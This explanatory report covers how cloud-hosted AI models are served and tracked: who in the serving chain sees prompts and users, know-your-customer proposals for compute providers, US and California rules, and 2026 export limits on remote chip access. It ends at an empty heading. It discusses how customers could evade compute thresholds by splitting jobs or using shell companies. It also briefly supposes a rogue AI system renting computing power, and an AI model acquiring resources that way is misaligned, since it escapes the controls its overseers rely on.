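# Tracking who controls cloud-hosted AI models and how they are delivered

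## What is a hosted AI model, and who takes part in serving it?

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and people use it over a network without receiving a copy of the model. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. A user types a request (the "prompt"), the text travels to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and the answer travels back. A customer's software can also send requests without a person typing them, through an interface called an API.

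The user learns very little from this exchange about whose machines ran the model, who else handled the text, or which model wrote the answer. Governments, which are outside the exchange, have the same problem. To find out whether a foreign military is using an American model, an official needs records kept by someone involved in serving it, and some reason to believe them, because examining the model itself does not show who is using it. Tracking hosted models means obtaining and testing such records through identity checks on customers, registers of models and their operators, and technical tests of what a service actually runs.

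### Weights and access

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or copy it again. A customer who only has access can get answers until the operator, the organisation that runs the model, closes the account. The operator can do that in minutes, but nobody can recall a copied file. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are therefore a gap in every tracking scheme.

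One company can also hold a model's weights while another sets terms for its use, so both have some control over the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and answers. The developer still sets terms by contract. AWS's *Data retention* lists two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, that a customer can use only after agreeing that AWS may keep and review the traffic, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic also decides which customers qualify for an exemption.

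### Training, inference and the size of a computation

Training produces a model's weights, which inference then uses to answer requests. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies renting out computing power should act as intermediaries for AI regulation, and they expect those companies to be able to tell training from inference. A very large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little to or from the internet. A service answering the public must constantly exchange data with the outside world.

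In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that identity checks on training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while checks on inference must handle a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Lawmakers began with training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari objects that these thresholds impose no duties on inference, even though an operator can get more out of a finished model by having it attempt a problem many times or reason for longer.

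The unit in these thresholds is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. The size of a computation is the total number of such steps:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and time is in seconds. Heim and colleagues give the example of reaching 10^26 operations with around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which implies a peak speed of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

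The provider renting out the chips already knows most of these terms. The bill gives the number of chips and the hours, and the chip's specification gives the peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain term, because the provider has to measure or assume it. At 100% utilisation, the same rental would yield 2.9 × 10^26 operations, which is the maximum possible. From the bill alone, the provider can tell that the customer did no more than that, but not how close the customer came to it, or whether the chips spent the three months on one large model, on a dozen small ones or on answering questions.

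A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second, and the 2023 order used both. Besides the 10^26 total for a training run, it required companies to report clusters of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at exactly that speed, fully used, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU AI Act, describes two ways to estimate the compute used in a training run, one based on the hardware and the other starting from the model's parameters, or weights. The hardware method suits a company that rents out the hardware and never sees the model, whereas the parameter method needs information that normally comes from the developer.

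### The serving chain

A chip supplier, such as Nvidia, sells the processors. A data-centre owner provides the building, power and cooling, and a compute provider rents out the machines inside. The developer trains the model, and the operator runs it to answer requests. A reseller buys access and sells it to a business customer, which builds a product, and the end user uses that product.

One company often fills several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, owns data centres, rents out chips, runs some models itself and sells access to other models. Heim and colleagues also count a company that uses only its own chips as a compute provider, so that a large AI firm cannot avoid the rules by saying it is not a customer.

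Suppose that a person puts a question to a writing app. The app buys from a reseller, and the reseller buys Anthropic's Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models. LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider*, a page in a reseller's catalogue, offers Claude by this route. Anthropic operates the service itself, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* sets out, and the buyer chooses between machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic's own. With the Azure machines, the view from each position is roughly this:

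| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| End user | The app and the answer | The reseller, the operator, the machines |
| App (business customer) | The user's account and internet address, the prompt, the answer | The machines that ran the model |
| Reseller | The app's account and payments; the prompt and answer in passing | Who the user is, unless the app passes that on |
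| Microsoft (marketplace and compute provider) | The reseller's subscription and bill; machine hours, power use, network traffic | The app's users; as a rule, the code and data on rented machines |
| Anthropic (developer and operator) | The prompt, the answer, usage for each account | The person behind the prompt, beyond a coded label at best |
| Chip supplier | Its own sales records | The request |

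A request carries less information about the user as it passes from the app to the model's supplier, sometimes by design. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company removes the internet address and other personal metadata from each prompt in its chat app before sending it on, so OpenAI or Anthropic sees a request from DuckDuckGo rather than from an individual. Resellers can pass on a little more. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes an optional label that an app can attach for each of its users. OpenRouter never forwards the label itself, but if a supplier requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the label in computing a hash, a scrambled code that distinguishes users without naming them. If the app sends no label, the supplier sees all its users as one, and a block that one of them triggers can apply to the whole account.

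AWS has a comparable tool, described in *IAM principal attribution*. A gateway that forwards requests for many users can tag each request with the user or tenant it came from. But the gateway writes the tags, so they show AWS only what the gateway's operator chooses to disclose. In any case, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the account holder is responsible for what its end users do. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account, and it may suspend access if nobody replies.

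The companies that can read a request's text are not necessarily those that can identify its author. OpenRouter stores metadata on every request, such as its length and how long the answer took, but keeps the text only when the customer opts in, when screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, or when the request goes to certain endpoints that retain text to prevent abuse. Each supplier behind OpenRouter has its own retention rules. In the Foundry example, Anthropic processes the prompt on Azure machines and stores any text it retains there, while safety scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems.

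The arrangement is reversed for OpenAI models that Azure sells directly in the same marketplace. Microsoft hosts those models itself and does not make the prompts available to OpenAI. A buyer therefore can't reliably tell who is running a model from the name on the invoice.

These arrangements also change. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let AWS share customers' traffic with the model's developer and was required for certain models. AWS now says that it shares no content with developers "today" and that it does any human review itself. An auditor who relied on the earlier terms would look for records at the developer instead of AWS.

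In some services, even the operator cannot read the prompt. Duck.ai offers two open-weight models through Tinfoil, which runs them in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. DuckDuckGo says that this prevents Tinfoil from seeing prompts or answers. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that Tinfoil has no text to give an investigator.

Customers also have difficulty tracing a model back to the companies behind it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a model called Composer 2 as its own. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and had not disclosed this. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot said in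 a public statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through the hosted platform of a third company, Fireworks, under a commercial agreement. The arrangement was not illicit, and a Cursor co-founder called the failure to disclose the base model a mistake, but ordinary customers who paid for Composer 2 had no record showing who had trained its base.

### Three things to find out

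A regulator may want to know who controls the weights, who runs the hardware, or who receives the output. These can all be different parties. On Bedrock, for example, AWS runs a model that Anthropic trained, and the person reading the output may be a customer of one of AWS's customers.

The main evidence of who controls a model's weights is the licence, the hosting contract and the list of people with administrative rights to open the file. These records are needed because copying a file leaves no trace, and two companies with identical copies look the same from outside. Composer 2 is a more complicated case because Cursor trained the model further, so its weights were no longer the ones Moonshot had released.

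Hardware is easier to observe because chips occupy a building, draw power and appear on bills. Heim and colleagues judge that billing data is very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Software logs are weaker evidence. Cloud companies record the region that handled a request, but Ansari notes that such a log shows where the request was admitted and routed, not which physical machine did the work.

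The approach to identifying the people and companies that receive a hosted model's output comes from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which are part of the effort against money laundering, require banks to establish who their customers are and keep records. A customer may be a front, so in riskier cases banks also look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Several proposals would place a similar duty on compute providers. Recipients of a hosted model's output are hard to identify because each company in the chain knows its immediate customer but seldom anyone further along. To trace an answer back to a person, an investigator may need records from the operator, the reseller and the app, and those records must share an identifier.

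### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari distinguishes three functions: monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring produces a record of what happened, such as the amount of text processed for each request. Verification provides evidence that the record is accurate, such as a signed statement from the hardware about which software it was running. Only enforcement intervenes, for example by blocking an answer or closing an account.

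Heim and colleagues make much the same distinctions, and they separate verification from enforcement because either can happen without the other. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of a police tip, without doing its own check. A check may also uncover a violation that should be reported to the regulator but doesn't require cutting off the customer.

Enforcement is the most mature of the three functions. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference by whether a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. All seven enforcement mechanisms met that test, as did four of the six for monitoring and four of the seven for verification. The three verification mechanisms that failed are the ones closest to proving what ran: attestation from a trusted execution environment, cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and hardware-backed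 certificates for each answer. Operators can already cut a customer off, but they cannot yet routinely prove to an outsider which model that customer was using. The ratings also depend on the operator cooperating. Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

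## How would a know-your-customer scheme for cloud computing work?

A compute provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but it may not know who that customer is. In 2023, no US law required cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring providers to run identity checks, modelled on those in banking, on the few customers who rent enough chips to train the most capable models.

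The proposal responded to a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over a network. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American cloud companies to lose market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

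They also argue that remote access is easier to control than chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Rented chips stay in the provider's building, and the provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can end the service at any time. A government could therefore allow small-scale use and restrict only the largest jobs. However, cutting off a customer stops a training run but does not recover a finished model the customer has already downloaded, so the checks have to come before or during the run.

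### Egan and Heim's proposal

The duty to check customers would apply to providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. Egan and Heim expect this to affect a small number of large companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. They leave open whether the duty should extend to firms that train on their own chips. Providers would check American customers as well as foreign ones, because American developers could also build a dangerous model. They would also confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, which Egan and Heim suggest could stop a rogue AI system from renting computing power.

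The checks would apply once a customer's computing reached a set number of operations, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer large enough to trigger the checks could afford them. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold in 2023, but the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would have covered more customers each year. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation. Egan and Heim therefore want government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

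Each provider would keep a running total of the computing power each customer uses, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim think few customers would reach it unexpectedly, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate them with sales staff in advance. Most customers would either exceed the threshold from the start or never come near it. The running total overstates the size of the final model because developers also use computing power for experiments and refinements, and a project may use two to four times as much as its final training run.

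A company above the threshold would supply its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and list its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would collect full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers, and check what it could against official registries. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would not meet the ownership test, though any of them could still meet the control test.

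The customer would also describe in general terms what it wanted the computing power for, and the provider would watch for usage that did not match. For example, a company that said it was serving a finished model might show the usage pattern of a training run. The provider would record every decision to grant or refuse above-threshold access so that investigators could review them later.

Providers would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, and would keep everyone else's records to themselves. A customer might match the profile by being on a US sanctions list, having an unclear source of funding, sending large amounts of data to a country of concern, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models of the day required.

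If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the provider to suspend or end that customer's service. Egan and Heim also want to change export rules so that providers would need a licence to supply above-threshold computing power to anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties subject to special export restrictions. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Providers that deliberately failed to comply would face penalties, and employees who reported violations might receive rewards.

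The customer's stated purpose is the least reliable part of this file. Egan and Heim accept that providers will often struggle to verify it, because providers promise not to look at customers' data and sometimes design their systems so that they can't.

### Four roles for the provider

In a later paper, published in 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

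As a securer, the provider protects a developer's weights and training data from theft, using guards, firewalls and software that isolates customers from each other. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but probably not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores information about customers and their usage, much of which it already collects for billing, and gives it to the authorities when the law requires. These records could help investigators trace a model to its developer after an accident or a crime.

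Verification requires more active work from the provider. If a developer reports that it used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to fall under a rule, the provider would compare that report with the actual usage and refer any inconsistency to the regulator. As an enforcer, the provider could demand proof that a developer had notified the government before a large training run began, or it could slow or stop the run.

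All four roles assume that the provider is independent of the customer. That independence is doubtful when a company such as Google trains models in its own data centres, or when a provider has a large financial stake in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic. Both sides then gain from fast progress and have a reason to collude in false reporting. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for compute providers themselves.

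### Inferring the type and size of a job

A provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues sort the available information by how close it comes to the computation itself:

| Information | What it can indicate | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill: type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Very difficult or impossible |
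| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or inference, and its approximate size | Yes, probably at some cost in efficiency |
| Machine: activity of the chips' cores and memory | How much computation the chips did | Yes, probably at some cost in efficiency |
| Content: code and training data | Which model ran and what data trained it | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

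A customer's bill gives only an upper limit on how much computation a job used. The provider can get a closer estimate from measurements on the machines, such as chip counters that record the number of instructions executed. This is still an upper limit for any one model, because some of the operations may have been for other work.

A provider would first look at the hardware to identify the type of job. A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is more likely than most to be planning a large training run. The provider can then look for the steady chip use and sparse internet traffic that distinguish training from inference. Six commercial compute providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that companies often already collect such data to improve their services.

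Software can do some of this sorting. Researchers at MIT released technical data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and programs trained on those data identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same result in a commercial data centre. The MIT researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware and a narrower range of scales than real customers would use. Telling ten known designs apart is also a different task from detecting a frontier training run that someone may be trying to hide.

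An error rate of 5% would also produce many false alarms when reportable jobs are rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 were reportable and the software misclassified 5% of both reportable and harmless jobs, it would flag nine or ten reportable jobs and about 50 harmless ones. A provider that reported every flagged job would mostly report innocent customers. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what they are running, that software check the declaration, and that staff follow up doubtful cases.

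They consider size estimates feasible now and think providers can probably recognise large-scale training and inference. They are less confident about customers who disguise their work, for example by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient methods. Disguise is expensive, since wasting even a tenth of a $50 million training run costs $5 million, but a government or a criminal group might pay that. Providers still cannot determine details such as the origin of the training data unless the customer reveals them or the hardware can verify them.

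### A threshold and a split job

Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses them at 40% of their peak speed. The fastest version of the H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The time needed to reach 10^26 operations is then:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

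With Egan and Heim's warning levels, the provider would receive alerts on about day 145 and about day 232. The result depends heavily on the assumed peak speed. At the lower speed implied by Heim and colleagues' 90-day example, the same cluster would need about 460 days. A rule that counts operations has to specify the peak speed, or two providers could report different totals for identical jobs.

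The customer could stay under the threshold by training for 145 days with one provider, saving the weights, and finishing the job with another. Each provider would record 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. The first warning would arrive just as the customer was leaving, and a customer who divided the work equally among three providers would trigger no warning. Banks use the term "structuring" for breaking a large transaction into pieces too small to report.

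Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed of computation as well as the total. In the example, each provider would still see a cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 290 days. Recording speed helps only if the rule specifies what length of run to assume, because the same cluster would complete only about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The customer could also run both halves at once, with 5,000 chips at each provider, so each would see half the speed. This is technically harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and developers prefer to keep them in one place.

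Providers could detect a job split between them by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. They also want official guidance on whether competitors may share this information under US antitrust law, and point out that the authorities have already accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Matching names won't help if the customer uses a different shell company with each provider. The providers would have to identify the same beneficial owner behind those companies.

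Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much training compute as the last, so if the threshold lies just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. Few companies can supply even one such share. This argument is persuasive for a run of 10^27 operations but doesn't hold for a run just over 10^26, which a developer could split between two providers.

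### The US attempt

The American effort began as a response to hackers who rented US servers for espionage and theft, then moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of their identity. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computing power on which customers run their own software. The department asked for comments that September and received 21.

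President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports when a foreign customer used American infrastructure to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended identity checks to customers of foreign resellers.

The department combined both orders in a rule proposed on 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. It was much broader than Egan and Heim's proposal because it covered foreign customers of any size, even those on free trials, but narrower because it did not require providers to verify the identity of American customers.

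Each provider would have written its own customer identification programme and let the department inspect a description of it. At a minimum, the provider would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome. The provider would then have used these details to identify foreign customers and verified both them and their beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim. An American's account would have needed verification only if it gained a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resold some of it to a foreigner.

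The AI provisions would have required a provider to report any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a model of the specified kind. "Knowledge" included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look into a transaction. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American supplier, which would have passed the information to the Commerce Department. BIS left the Secretary of Commerce to set and update the technical definition of a reportable model. The proposal would also have let the Secretary restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign persons, or for all customers in a foreign jurisdiction, after finding that they were involved in malicious cyber activity.

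These provisions covered customers who could install software of their choice on rented machines, not people who only send questions to a finished model. The rule could therefore have helped to identify a hosted model's operator or developer, but not its users. Identifying users is left to the AI companies' own checks.

The proposal drew 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. i2Coalition (2024), a trade body for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the list of covered services had no coherent scope. It included services for delivering web content and translating domain names, which have little to do with training AI. The group also complained that providers could not tell what would count as a sufficiently "risk-based" programme, and that the rule did not account for how little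 some of them know about their customers.

The department had planned to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule, but it appears never to have published one. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The separate US rule of November 2026 attaches licence duties to remote access, unlike the 2024 proposal.

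### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed its own version in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters and treated American and foreign customers alike. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. If the customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator would have had to validate the information. The operator would also have had to log the internet addresses used for access, keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

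The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak of about 10^19, so a company that owned only those chips would have had no duty to check the customer, even though they could perform 10^26 operations, the bill's initial threshold for a covered model, in 290 days. The duty would have applied if a company rented out the same number of chips as part of a cluster ten times larger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

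### The evidence from banking

Banks have applied customer checks for decades, at great expense. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022 on compliance with financial crime rules, which covers much more than identity checks. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, had a 2024 budget allocation of $229 million, so private companies bear nearly all of the cost.

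The known benefits are small by comparison. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize and freeze far less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. The checks may also deter some criminals or make hiding money more expensive, and bank records help in prosecutions. But the figure gives little reason to expect customer checks alone to stop a determined buyer of computing power.

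US banking history also suggests that reporting rules have little effect until they are enforced. Egan and Heim write that regulators failed to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums among several accounts or days. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

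Shell companies have been harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped that a FinCEN rule due to take effect in January 2024 would help, because it required companies registered in the US to disclose their beneficial owners to the government. But FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US in March 2025, so a compute provider would now have much less government help in finding the owners of an American shell company than Egan and Heim expected.

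In other ways compute should be easier to police than money. Banks process transactions for millions of customers, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would cover a few providers and a few very large customers, so each check could be far more thorough. Heim and colleagues compare this to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. The 2024 federal proposal would have lost much of this advantage by applying to every foreign customer, however small. Customers also lose more by splitting up compute than by splitting up money, because a training run slows down when its chips are far apart, while $9,000 is as useful in one account as in another.

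### Privacy and foreign customers

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), a submission from a technology-policy think tank, supports the aim of keeping malicious foreign actors off American servers. But it argues that the proposed rule would fail to do so, and that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. Some commenters in 2021 had already predicted that experienced hackers would get around identity checks.

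Egan and Heim reply that their narrower scheme relies on billing totals and hardware orders, so the provider does not have to read anything the customer stores or runs. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme would apply to large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more strictly than companies. This answers the worry about customers' code and data, but the file on a company's owners would still contain their home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers, which are personal data protected by those laws.

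Foreign governments may also object. Europe's top court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the US because they did not sufficiently protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues also report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European company might reasonably fear that a file created for AI oversight would be used for other purposes. For allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose letting the provider report to the customer's own government, which could then share some information with the US government.

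CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that foreign providers would not have to follow the BIS proposal, and it urges the US to agree common requirements with its allies. BIS planned to reach foreign resellers through their contracts with American suppliers, but it excluded American companies' foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a US provider. Akin Gump's summary records a concern that even well-meaning AI developers might move to foreign providers to avoid the checks.

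Both groups of proposers accept that a US-only scheme would weaken over time. They would start with diplomacy and an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. If that failed, the US and its partners could refuse to export advanced chips to countries without adequate checks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while those countries had no good alternative supplier.

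## What does US law now require of those who rent out AI chips?

US law still doesn't generally require compute providers to identify their customers, because the Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule it proposed in 2024. Since 19 November 2026, however, anyone who supplies or runs advanced AI chips in a foreign data centre has needed a licence from BIS if that data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Operators can't tell whether they have reached that amount without finding out who their customers are, so the licence rule in effect requires those who rent out such chips abroad to check their customers.

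### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, mainly covered shipments to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer have a subsidiary in Malaysia buy the chips on its behalf. But the rule did not state whether a data centre that rented out a chip was holding it "for" the tenant.

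According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal briefing, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. On that view, a Malaysian company could lawfully own a chip in Malaysia and let engineers in Shanghai use it remotely.

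A market grew up around this reading. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced US chips in the early 2020s, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. It attributes the rise mostly to data centres that sold computing power to China, and partly to smuggling. Import figures can't separate the two, because chips rented to Chinese customers and chips later smuggled out enter the country in the same way. The figures also include chips that served local and American customers.

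Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, among its most advanced, were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, but does not explain how they got there or on what terms China Telecom used them. It also reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators to earn at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia would be unlikely to set that condition unless some of its customers were close to that limit.

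In its last week, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries, and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removes it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed with it, including the control on model weights and an authorisation scheme for trusted data centres.

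Some of its customer checks survived in another form. The current administration has imposed many of the same checks one country or one licence at a time, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. For example, when the administration authorised chips for certain Middle Eastern countries, it said any licence would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

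### The January 2026 conditions for chips going to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the policy of refusing all licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. To get a licence, an exporter must show, among other things, that the company receiving the chips checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The policy also caps the volume of chips at 50% of what the exporter sells in the US and requires an outside laboratory to test them.

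Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are from, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS therefore receives the names of these users, who are the chip buyer's customers, before the chips ship. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no financial stake in the deal.

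These conditions apply only to exporters who seek a licence under the policy, so they did not cover a data centre in Malaysia that had bought its chips without needing a licence.

### The trigger in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and the bureau is taking comments afterwards. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout, which a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".

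The rule restricts computing power for companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives or will give such companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS decides applications case by case.

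TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. To calculate it, one takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication stops a chip from looking more powerful for that reason alone. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

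990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Newer chips have a higher total processing performance (TPP), so fewer of them would reach the limit.

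This is very little computing power by the standards of frontier training. If the 760 chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations would be:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power as a small order, without a licence. A cluster at the limit would take over a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties only on clusters more than 130 times as fast.

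The limit is too low to be aimed only at the largest training runs. BIS says it is targeting computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and running them probably explains the low figure better. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10% of their peak speed, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for memory during inference, 760 H100s could produce around 380,000 tokens per second. That is roughly 33 million 1,000-token answers a day, enough for a sizeable commercial service. The same chips could also train smaller models or adapt an existing open-weight model.

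Another difference is that BIS counts the computing capacity that restricted companies can access, while Egan and Heim use a running total of operations. A company that rents 700 H100s for ten years therefore stays below BIS's limit throughout.

### Applying the limit to a rental

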